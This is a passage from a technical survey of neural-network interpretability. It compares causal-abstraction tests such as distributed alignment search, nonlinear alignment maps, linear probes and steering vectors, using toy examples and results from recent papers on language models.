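where z′ is the value in the source. If z′ differs from z, the result has the right sign when cos θ (cos θ + 3 sin θ) is greater than one half, which is true for angles between about −9 and 81 degrees. Half of all the directions in the plane therefore have an IIA of 100 per cent. They include unit 1 at 0 degrees and the mean difference (1, 3, 0, 0) at 72 degrees, but not unit 2 at 90 degrees. Dividing unit 2 by ten moves the range to between −37 and 53 degrees, although unit 1 still passes and unit 2 still fails.

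Training might not select either of the two natural candidates. Suppose the first output is a probability that rises with h1 + h3. The usual loss keeps falling as the network assigns more probability to the right answer, so within this plane it favours the direction that moves unit 1 furthest, at about 36 degrees. A swap along that direction can take unit 1 from −1 to about 3.2, a value it never has on natural inputs. Some directions outside the plane also pass the test, including some that combine the unread unit 2 with the dormant unit 3.

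### An equality task and an entailment task

In their main experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small feed-forward network to compare two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, it is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but "false" for (A, B, C, C). The network answered perfectly, even for objects it had not seen in training. The researchers wanted to know whether it first worked out if each pair matched and then compared the two results.

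In the first layer of the 16-unit network, DAS found subspaces for the two intermediate results with an IIA of 100 per cent. A search through groups of neighbouring units reached only 60 per cent, and the individual units closest to the DAS subspaces reached only 73 per cent. In the second and third layers, DAS reached at most 57 and 50 per cent. It also stayed close to 50 per cent in every layer when the algorithm's only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object. Geiger, Wu and colleagues took the best of three runs and calculated these figures on the pairs used to train R, so the figures show that suitable subspaces exist but are weaker evidence that the same subspaces would work for new pairs.

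The second experiment used BERT, which the researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence entails another. The two sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The algorithm had one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS matched both variables with an IIA of 100 per cent in the ninth layer.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues then found a smaller subspace within the one for entailment that behaved like the identity of the first word, with an IIA of up to 98 per cent. They concluded that the larger subspace held the identities of the two words rather than their relation. Later layers could compute the relation from the words, so swapping both words had the same effect as swapping the relation. When they tried to divide the equality network's subspace for a matching pair in the same way, the IIA was only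 about 50 per cent. A perfect IIA therefore shows that a subspace has the effect of a variable, but the network may not have computed that variable yet.

### Comparing methods on a benchmark

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with other ways of finding subspaces in several language models. One task, RAVEL, uses facts about cities. If we replace the activations in the "continent" subspace for a prompt about Paris with those from a prompt about a city in Asia, the model should place Paris in Asia but still output the right country and language. Half of the test prompts are about the swapped attribute and half are about another, so a method can't succeed by swapping everything.

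The alternatives to DAS learn a mask that selects which axes to swap from a fixed set, which can be individual units, principal components or sparse-autoencoder features. Like DAS, the mask is trained on the algorithm's outputs, but it can't create new directions.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) added two extensions of DAS, both from one team. One passes the features through tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The other also uses a small neural network to mix the features during training. The table gives the IIA on RAVEL for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

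| Method | Continent (%) | Country (%) | Language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Mask over units | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Mask over principal components | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Whole activation vector | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |
| DAS with tanh | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| DAS with tanh and a small network | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |

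DAS did best among the original methods. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, since DAS is the only one that builds its directions to fit the algorithm. Sparse-autoencoder features did no better than individual units, although researchers train autoencoders specifically to find meaningful directions. The two extensions scored 8 to 12 percentage points higher than DAS on average across layers.

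The carry variable was much harder to find. DAS averaged 54 per cent in Llama and reached 65 per cent in the best layer. Mueller and colleagues describe the results for the smaller Gemma 2 model as no better than chance. The version with tanh did not improve on DAS in Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a nonlinear form. A search limited to linear subspaces cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

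Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible map can find variables that the model doesn't have, much as a powerful probe can memorise its task. They want further controls before anyone concludes that the gains from nonlinear methods come from variables in the model itself.

### How an unrestricted map can match any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) points out that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map between activations and variables. DAS rotates the activation vector, swaps some coordinates and rotates it back. We can replace the rotation with any invertible function φ. We then compute φ(h) and φ(h_source), copy the chosen coordinates from the second to the first, and apply φ⁻¹ to return to ordinary activations.

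Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, every network matches every algorithm for the task it performs, under five assumptions:

- **Countable inputs:** We can list the possible inputs one by one, as we can with all finite strings of text.
- **No lost information:** Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- **Reachable outputs:** For each layer and each possible output, some activation vector in that layer makes the network produce that output.
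- **Enough room:** The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- **Correct answers:** The network solves the task on every input.

They argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models. For example, they proved that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely loses no information about its input, if we ignore rounding. Reachability can fail in theory when a model has a very large vocabulary, but they cite evidence that it usually holds in practice.

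The proof relies on a countable set of natural inputs producing only countably many activation vectors, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. We can therefore choose φ so that it maps any two of these vectors to points that differ in every coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the input, and with it the value of every variable in the algorithm.

A swap combines coordinates from different inputs, which usually gives a combination that no natural input produces. Nothing has fixed what φ⁻¹ does with such combinations. For each one, we can compute the algorithm's output and have φ⁻¹ return an activation vector that makes the network produce it. There are enough suitable vectors to give each combination a different one, so φ stays invertible. The network then appears to follow the algorithm only because φ contains a lookup table of the algorithm's outputs.

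The lookup table for the four-unit network can be small. Let φ leave every activation vector unchanged, except that it swaps (1, −3, 0, s) with (−1, 3, 0, s) for both values of s. None of these vectors occurs on a natural input, so the second coordinate of φ(h) still equals 3z when the network runs without intervention. If we take a base with z = +1 and copy in the second coordinate from a source with z = −1, we get (1, −3, 0, s). φ⁻¹ turns this into (−1, 3, 0, s), and the first output becomes negative, as in the algorithm. The intervention also works with a base of z = −1 and a source of z = +1.

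With this map, unit 2 has an IIA of 100 per cent although neither output depends on it. We meant to swap only the copy in unit 2, but φ⁻¹ also changed unit 1. An unrestricted map therefore removes the main advantage of the causal test over a probe.

### Perfect scores on untrained language models

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that gradient descent can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could, using maps built from reversible neural networks, which are nonlinear but easy to invert. They first repeated the equality experiment. With linear maps, the IIA for the two intermediate results fell sharply by the third layer, as in the original study. With nonlinear maps, it was close to perfect in all three layers, so the results no longer showed that the variables belonged to a particular layer. The most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80 per cent in the first layer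 even when the network being studied had random weights.

They then tested Pythia language models on a task that involves two names. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, even though these models had not learned any language, let alone this algorithm.

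The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. Sutter and colleagues used a map with eight layers to align it with the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training they examined, including those before it began to solve the task. They could also align the two smallest models with the algorithm, although these never learned the task.

These results go beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task. But the experiments fell short of the theorem when the algorithm for the equality task stored the first object. None of the maps did much better than 50 per cent in that case, although further tests suggested that the network's activations did identify the object. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible networks were too small to learn the map.

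Linear maps were more discriminating. In the 410-million-parameter model, their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to 100 per cent only at the end of training. But a linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had already seen a milder form of this problem when they applied DAS to untrained networks on the equality task. Its IIA was no better than chance in small networks, but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Even a linear search can find more to exploit in a large random layer, so an untrained network of the same size is a useful control.

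Sutter and colleagues call the choice between maps the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss variables that the network uses, while a sufficiently flexible one can find any variable. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. They compare this with the older dispute over how powerful a probe should be, which interventions were supposed to avoid.

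### Control without explanation

In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is empty without restrictions. They say that a network implements an algorithm, relative to a class of permitted maps, if some map in the class re-describes the network so that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it. If the class contains every invertible function, every network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task.

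They see this as a stronger version of an old philosophical problem. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that loose definitions of computation make it trivially easy for a physical system to implement one. David Chalmers and others responded that a system must also have the right causal structure. The theorem shows that even causal structure is too weak a requirement if we can divide the system into variables however we like.

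Geiger, Harding and Icard nevertheless defend the permissive definition, because even a contrived map gives real control. In the four-unit network, the map that exchanges a few vectors lets us set the first output by changing the second coordinate. They see little reason for a stricter definition if we care only about controlling a fixed system on a fixed set of inputs.

Such a map may not provide a good explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit for the equality task that computes whether the first pair matches, and separately computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part of this circuit checks whether the second pair matches. We can still define a variable for the second pair, because its value follows from the other two results. Under a suitable map, the circuit then implements the algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results. But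 to change the variable for the first pair while keeping the one for the second, we have to replace one of the circuit's operations with a different one. Many people would deny that the circuit really runs this algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition is about which explanations are good, not about what implementation is.

On their view, a good explanation should help predict what the system will do on new inputs or after further training. We can criticise the contrived map for the four-unit network on these grounds. Suppose z can also be 2, which gives the activations (2, 6, 0, s), and take a source with z = −1. Swapping unit 1 gives (−1, 6, 0, s), and the first output is negative, as it should be. Under the contrived map, copying the second coordinate gives (2, −3, 0, s). The lookup table has no entry for this vector, so φ⁻¹ leaves it unchanged and the first output stays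 positive.

Sutter and colleagues found the same weakness when they worked with a language model. A nonlinear map had low IIA on names that were not in the map's training data. They too suggest that generalisation should be central to judging such maps.

The argument also affects claims about representation. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that part of a network can take its content from the variable it matches in the algorithm. If we allow every map, this account implies far too many representations, and unit 2 again counts as representing z. They conclude that causal role alone is not enough to explain behaviour beyond the cases we have studied.

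Geiger, Harding and Icard favor linear maps because a subspace that fits the way the network works is, they argue, more likely to respond correctly to new inputs. They cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how language models would perform on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira. They don't make linearity part of the definition, however, and they expect the right restriction to differ between systems and tasks. They knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a large pretrained language model, but some small recurrent networks store a sequence by using a vector's direction for the symbol and its size for the position, so symbols at different positions can share a line.

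The reply gives us a good reason to reject maps that work only as lookup tables, but not a way to decide which maps to accept. Testing on new examples is not enough if they closely resemble the old ones. The nonlinear maps scored perfectly on sentences held out from training and failed only when the names were also new. A researcher therefore has to decide which differences between inputs should not matter, which depends on what the variable is supposed to be. Generalisation doesn't make the subspace unique either, since when z is 2, swapping along (1, 3, 0, 0) works just as well as swapping unit 1.

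A causal definition therefore needs an assumption about how the network encodes information, just as a definition based on decoding needs a family of probes. The claim "this subspace represents the carry" is incomplete until we specify the algorithm, the inputs and the permitted maps. The causal test can reject a copy of the carry that a linear probe would accept but the network doesn't use, but only if we restrict the maps, for example to rotations.

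## Trade-offs between predicting a feature and controlling behaviour

Even among linear directions, the best predictor of a feature can be a poor choice for changing behaviour. A probe becomes more accurate by cancelling noise, and the units it uses to do this may have no effect on the output. A steering vector, however, has to change the parts of the activations that later layers use.

### A two-unit example

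As an example, suppose a layer has two units and a feature is present in half of the inputs. The average activation vector is (0, 0) without the feature and (2, 0) with it, so the mean difference is d = (2, 0). Within each of these two classes, both units follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The within-class covariance matrix Σ therefore has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1).

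For data like these, the best linear probe is Fisher's linear discriminant, which has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹d ≈ (10.5, −9.5).

These weights are proportional to (1, −0.9). Unit 2 gets a large negative weight even though its average is the same in both classes, because it shares most of its noise with unit 1. Subtracting 0.9 times unit 2 from unit 1 cuts the within-class variance from 1 to 0.19 and leaves the class averages just as far apart.

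To compare directions as probes, we divide the distance between the class averages along each direction by the within-class standard deviation. This gives 2/√0.19 ≈ 4.59 for the best probe and 2 for the mean difference. If both classes are normally distributed along each direction, the AUROC is Φ(4.59/√2) ≈ 0.9994 for the best probe and Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92 for the mean difference, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

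Although the probe predicts the feature better, the mean difference is better for steering if the output being steered depends only on unit 1. A step of length 1 along the mean difference raises unit 1 by 1. A step of the same length along the probe raises unit 1 by only 1/√1.81 ≈ 0.74 and lowers unit 2 by 0.67. The change in unit 2 could disturb other outputs that depend on it.

In this example, adding the mean difference, (2, 0), to the activations of inputs without the feature also gives them exactly the same distribution as the activations of inputs with it. Whatever the later layers compute from these two units will then be distributed as if the feature were present. A step of the same length in the probe's direction moves the average to about (1.5, −1.3), which is not the centre of either class.

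But the mean difference doesn't always produce the larger effect. Suppose the network uses h1 − 0.9h2, the same combination as the best probe. A step of length 1 along the probe then changes this value by 1.35, compared with 1 for the mean difference. The activations are the same whichever combination the network uses, so they don't determine which direction steers more strongly.

The 0.74 figure also depends on the coordinates. If we double unit 2's activation and halve any later weights that multiply it, the mean difference is still (2, 0), but the best probe becomes proportional to (1, −0.45). Its AUROC stays the same, but a step of length 1 along it now moves unit 1 by 0.91. In general, if h becomes Dh, a steering vector v must become Dv to have the same effect, while a probe's weights w must become (D⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same output. Using a probe's weights as a steering vector therefore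 requires choosing how to measure lengths and angles.

### Measuring and intervening at a language model's output

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows how the two kinds of vector are related just before a language model's output. The model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x) and has a fixed vector γ(y) for every word y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

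A concept here is something about the output that can change on its own, such as gender in "king" and "queen". The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* explains that a concept need not be something the model distinguishes. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and language are causally separable, since English has "king" and "queen" and French has "roi" and "reine". Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not causally separable, because a word can't undergo both changes at once.

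Suppose that, for every pair of words differing only in gender, the difference between their vectors is a positive multiple of one vector γ_W. Then

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x) · γ_W,

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. So γ_W measures gender in the same way as a linear probe. Unlike a trained probe, it doesn't pick up correlated features. If French texts were mostly about men, a trained probe could use language as evidence of gender, but γ_W would not.

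A vector λ_W for intervening on gender has to meet different conditions:

λ_W · γ_W > 0, and λ_W · γ_Z = 0 for every concept Z that is causally separable from gender.

Adding λ_W to λ(x) then makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds between "king" and "roi".

We can see the difference with four words in two dimensions: "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (2, 1). The vector for gender is γ_W = (1, 0), and the one for language is γ_Z = (1, 1). Steering with (1, 0) raises the log-odds of both "queen" and "roi" over "king" by 1, so it changes language as well as gender. Steering with (1, −1) has the same effect on gender and none on language. We therefore measure gender along (1, 0) but steer along (1, −1) to change it without changing language.

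Park and colleagues make the two coincide by changing the inner product, the rule that determines lengths and angles. A causal inner product makes the vectors of causally separable concepts perpendicular. Their formulas are

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v and λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_W,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, with every word in the vocabulary counted equally. For the four words above, this gives λ_W = (4, −4), which has the same direction as (1, −1). If we replace each word vector γ with Cov(γ)^(−1/2) γ and each context vector λ with Cov(γ)^(1/2) λ, the model's probabilities stay the same and the vectors for measuring and intervening become identical.

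The formula assumes that a causal inner product exists and that a space of n dimensions has n mutually separable concepts whose vectors span it. It also assumes that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the products λ_W · γ and λ_Z · γ are uncorrelated whenever W and Z are separable. Even under these assumptions, n positive numbers remain undetermined. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and say they have no principle for choosing them.

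Multiplying a measuring vector by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives a steering vector, while multiplying the mean difference d by Σ⁻¹ gives the best probe. The two formulas don't conflict, because Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors and Σ is the covariance of the activations.

Park and colleagues tested their account on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, using 27 concepts such as gender, plural nouns and the change from French to Spanish. For almost every concept, the differences between paired words aligned with a common direction much better than the differences between random words did. The clear exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts, such as "bus" and "seats". Under the causal inner product, the vectors for most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular. The vector for French to Spanish separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, but the vector for gender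 did not separate them.

The intervention test used 15 prompts that the model would normally complete with "king", such as "Long live the". Adding the intervention vector for gender raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king". When the largest amount of the vector was added, the five most likely words after "Long live the" were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women".

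These results fit the theory, but LLaMA-2 provides only weak evidence that a special inner product is necessary, because most separable concepts in this model were also roughly perpendicular under the ordinary Euclidean inner product. This surprised the researchers. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product separated the concepts properly, but the Euclidean one did not.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, point out a weakness in the intervention test. The odds between "King" and "king" can stay constant while both words lose probability to an unrelated one. They describe adding a probe's weights to an activation vector as a "type mismatch" and propose dual steering instead. It moves λ in small steps Δλ that solve

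Cov(γ | λ) Δλ = εβ,

where β is the probe's weight vector and ε is a small number. The covariance now weights each word by its current probability, so it has to be recalculated at every step. They proved that, among all context vectors with a given probe reading, the one reached by dual steering changes the distribution over next words the least, if such a minimum exists.

In Gemma 3 4B, they steered a prompt ending in "to build and" so that the next verb would be "maintains" instead of "maintain". Ordinary steering with the probe also shifted a good deal of probability to the unrelated word "to", while dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" to "maintains". Across their tests, dual steering preserved unrelated concepts better. But when they used the mean difference between context vectors, ordinary steering often kept the probability on the relevant words too. Both papers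 study only the vectors that feed directly into the output, whereas researchers usually steer at intermediate layers.

### Directions between the probe and the mean difference

Earlier studies of intermediate layers compared a few fixed directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) cites two studies in which the mean-difference direction could steer better than a trained probe. One of them is *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2024), which examines true and false statements. Sadeghi and Becker also cite a later comparison in which the two directions detected concepts equally well but had different effects as interventions.

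To find out where between these two directions each task works best, Sadeghi and Becker used the formula

w(r) ∝ (Σ + rI)⁻¹ d,

where I is the identity matrix and r ≥ 0 controls how much the direction corrects for noise. With r = 0, it is Fisher's discriminant, provided that Σ has an inverse. As r grows, it approaches the mean difference. In the two-unit example, the trade-off looks like this:

| r | Direction | AUROC as a probe | Change in unit 1 for a step of length 1 |
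|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.9) | 0.999 | 0.74 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 0.988 | 0.91 |
| 10 | (1, −0.08) | 0.936 | 1.00 |
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 0.921 | 1.00 |

Sadeghi and Becker tested 14 directions of this kind for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The probes had to distinguish true from false answers, or positive from negative reviews. The steering vectors had to make the true answer more likely relative to the best false one, or make positive words more likely after "Overall, the experience was". They compared all directions at the same level of side effects, defined as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on 200 unrelated sentences. Otherwise a direction could have seemed better at steering just because it disturbed the model more.

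In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best when r was close to the average within-class variance per dimension. The AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 there, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best when r was 10 to 316 times the average variance, much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, steering with a direction close to the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of steering with the mean difference.

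They then repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For both steering and probing, the best range included every direction that scored within one standard error of the best. In 59 combinations, the best range for steering lay further towards the mean difference than the best range for probing, although the two ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the same direction was best for both and the mean difference had almost no effect on the output.

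How well a direction steered depended on the texts. In the main sentiment experiment, the probe used up to 120 words of a review, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the added phrase. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly. When Sadeghi and Becker used the short prompts for both the probe and steering, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56 to 31 per cent in Qwen.

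For truthfulness, removing an instruction from the steering prompt matched the texts. In Gemma, this cut the mean difference's effect by about two thirds, and the direction near the best probe then steered 30 per cent more strongly than the mean difference. In all six combinations, however, the best direction for steering was still closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. The evidence that the two tasks work best with different directions is therefore stronger than the evidence for any rule about which direction to steer with.

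A simple model accounts for most of the pattern. It assumes that a push affects behaviour only through its component along the mean difference. A direction's effect then depends on its angle to the mean difference and on how far we can push before reaching the permitted side effect. This model predicted the best steering range in all six main combinations. Directions near the best probe had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large.

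Probes also transferred better than mean differences when Sadeghi and Becker moved both between models, using linear maps fitted on unrelated text. The probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. The mean differences had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the target model's own mean differences, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. The maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral ones, which may explain part of the loss.

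These findings concern directions calculated from averages and covariances. A trained probe can have different weights, especially when a layer has more dimensions than there are training examples. Fixing the side effect controls for disturbance only on unrelated text, so one direction could still disrupt the task itself more than another.

### Breaking directions into autoencoder features

A probe combines many parts of the activations, and only some of them may affect the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these parts in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of directions. They studied a truth probe at one layer of Gemma 2 9B while the model judged statements after being instructed to answer deceptively.

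One ranking ordered the autoencoder's 16,384 features by how well each feature's direction aligned with the probe. Another ordered them by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each feature. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common. A further test removed equally large sets of features from the activations and measured how often the model's answer changed.

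| Removed from the activations | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1 |
| 16 features to which the output was most sensitive | 5.4 |
| 16 features chosen for their contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6 |
| 16 random features | 0.8 |
| The whole probe direction | 18.1 |

In a separate comparison, features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 per cent of answers, while an equal number of shared features changed 13 per cent. But the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as the shared features did. Alignment with a probe is therefore a poor guide to which features matter for behaviour.

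The paper's title suggests a broader conclusion than these results support. The whole probe direction did affect the model's answers. Tiwari and colleagues also found the most effective set of features using information about the probe alone, once they considered how strongly each feature was active as well as its alignment. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap narrowed to 12.2 per cent for shared features against 8.5 per cent for probe-only features. Removing the shared features mostly changed "True" to "False" and made the model slightly less accurate, so it didn't restore honest answers.

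In *Behavior Is Not Representation* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Shukla tested whether a vector that steers a model towards a concept also encodes that concept. If it does, an autoencoder should break the vector down into features that include the one for the concept. The test covered 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The matching feature appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time, and no combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour but were almost perpendicular to the matching features.

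This is good evidence that steering vectors and autoencoder features are different things, but it doesn't show which of them represents the concept. Autoencoder features are not ground truth, since a concept may be spread over many features or matched to an unsuitable one. A steering vector also need not resemble the activations the autoencoder was trained on.

### Predicting where steering will work

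Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that a trained linear probe was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering by adding mean differences at the early layers did not change the output.

Instead of a trained probe, Billa uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations. A layer's score is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct next word first. Across 24 two-valued concepts, a concept's highest score at any layer predicted how well steering could work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Gemma, steering towards "Paris" at layer 22 changed the continuation of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France". The same kind of steering had no effect at the middle layer, where the logit lens scored zero.

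Billa distinguishes layers that do not yet contain a piece of information from layers that contain it in a form the output step cannot read directly. For geography questions, a nonlinear probe recovered every answer, but the logit lens recovered at most 28 per cent of them. Adding a mean difference fails in the second kind of layer, although Billa suggests that nonlinear methods might succeed. An early layer that does not respond to steering may therefore still contain information that later layers use.

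The logit lens is also only a partial explanation. Many concepts had scores near zero and almost no steering effect, which raises the overall correlation between score and effect. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models. Steering also failed for odd and even numbers despite a moderate score, because the steering vector did not point towards the word "odd".

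Other work offers different reasons for failed steering. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts seemed impossible to steer until the researchers slightly changed which tokens and layers they used to find the steering vectors. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes that the difference between two activation vectors mixes several overlapping concepts, and that the mix varies between inputs. If so, a direction that works on average could have unexpected effects on a particular prompt.

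### Costs, coverage and errors

The table below compares the two criteria. It counts errors relative to the question of whether the network uses the feature.

| | Predictive criterion | Causal criterion |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Activations and feature values | An expected change in output, and new runs of the network |
| Use during training | At any stage | Once the network has relevant behaviour |
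| Features with no known behaviour | Can be tested | Cannot be tested directly |
| Typical false positives | Unread copies, correlated features | Dormant directions, general disruption, overly flexible maps |
| Typical false negatives | Features in a form the probe cannot read | Features tested with the wrong vector, layer or token |

Testing whether a direction controls behaviour can take much more computation than testing whether it predicts a feature. In Sadeghi and Becker's main experiment, one run of the model on each text was enough to test all 14 directions as probes. Testing them as steering vectors at six strengths took 84 runs per prompt, plus more to measure side effects. When they extended the study to ten layers, they reduced the number of directions to six, and for a third concept they tested only the probes. Methods such as DAS also require training a subspace. The logit lens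 can narrow the search, and Billa estimates that it reduces the computation needed to choose a layer by a factor of about 30 in a model with 32 layers.

Lampinen and colleagues chose a predictive definition because it takes little compute to apply, which matters most when following a network throughout training. A predictive measure can also detect a feature before the network can use it to perform the task. We learn little from a failed intervention at that stage, since there may be no correct behaviour to change. But even an untrained network can pass a predictive test, so causal tests are better for finding out when the network starts to use the feature.

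A causal test also requires researchers to know what the feature should do. For gender, Park, Choe and Veitch's method can use pairs such as "king" and "queen", but no obvious pair of output words corresponds to whether a passage came from a medical record. A probe needs only labelled passages, so predictive methods are more suitable for exploring what a network contains.

Causal tests need their own controls, because almost any disturbance can change an answer the model is unsure about. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards replying "I don't know" to factual questions. On questions the models answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering along the mean-difference direction raised the share of such replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Steering along random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points.

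Requiring both prediction and control does not remove every false positive. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that directions labelled "correctness" may instead track the probability the model assigns to an answer. They trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one as the positive example. These probes still selected correct answers to new questions, and on two benchmarks they outperformed a baseline that used each answer's average log-probability.

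Yu and colleagues found a similar confusion in steering. In Gemma 3 4B, a vector built to favour correct answers favoured whichever answer the model already gave more probability, even when it was wrong. If correct answers are usually more probable, a direction for the model's own preference could pass both a predictive and a causal test for correctness. Testing on questions where the model prefers a wrong answer would reveal the mistake.

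The choice of direction depends on its purpose. A monitor that only has to detect a feature can use the most accurate probe, even if that probe puts weight on units that only cancel noise. For control, the mean difference is a reasonable starting point, but researchers should compare it with other directions on new prompts and measure the side effects. To explain how a network produces its output, they can find candidate subspaces with predictive methods, which take less compute, and then test only those candidates with interventions.

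## Testing a predictive subspace by intervention

### Flipping labels along the difference vector

Lampinen and colleagues found their feature representations by regression, then tested them by intervention in one trained network, the small perceptron that outputs one easy and one hard feature. For each feature, they subtracted the activations the regression predicts when the feature is absent from those it predicts when the feature is present. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference vector on every test input and counted how many of the network's labels changed.

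Steps along the easy feature's vector could flip every easy label without changing any hard label. Steps along the hard feature's vector could flip every hard label, and changed easy labels only when the steps were extremely large. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that both representations are causally sufficient and specific. The evidence comes from one small network at the end of training.

Shorter steps were enough to flip the hard feature's labels. This follows from the variance each feature explains, which is proportional to the squared length of its mean difference when the features are equally common. The easy feature explained about ten times as much variance as the hard one, so its mean difference should be about three times as long. The shorter steps therefore don't mean that the network depends more on the hard feature, although that feature may be less robust to disturbances because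 smaller changes can flip it.

A successful test can leave questions open, as in the four-unit network with activations h = (z, 3z, 0, s). The difference vectors are (2, 6, 0, 0) for z and (0, 0, 0, 2) for s. If we move each input's activations along the vector for z, towards the opposite value of z, the first output flips once the step is longer than 3.16, half the vector's length. If we do the same for s, the second output flips once the step is longer than 1. Neither step affects the other output, so both vectors pass.

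We can also test the two parts of the vector for z separately. Take an input with z = +1. Subtracting (0, 6, 0, 0) turns (1, 3, 0, s) into (1, −3, 0, s), which changes neither output. Subtracting (2, 0, 0, 0) gives (−1, 3, 0, s) and flips the first output. Passing the test therefore shows that at least part of a subspace causes the output, but other parts may have no effect.

Part of the test is also easier to pass than it seems, because steering along the mean difference has to work in any perfectly accurate network when the layer is like the one tested. The regressions came from the perceptron's last hidden layer, which feeds each output through a single weighted sum. Suppose the network labels a feature as present whenever w · h + b is positive, and its labels are always correct. Then w · h + b is positive on average when the feature is present and negative on average when it is absent,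 so w · d must be positive, where d is now the mean difference itself. Adding t times d raises the sum by t(w · d) on every input, so a large enough t changes every "absent" label to "present".

The effect on the other output is more informative. If that output has weights v, its sum changes by t(v · d), which is zero only if the sum has the same average with and without the feature. Even a small v · d produces a large change when t is large enough, which would explain why extremely large steps along the hard feature's vector also changed easy labels.

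### What steering, removal and swapping show

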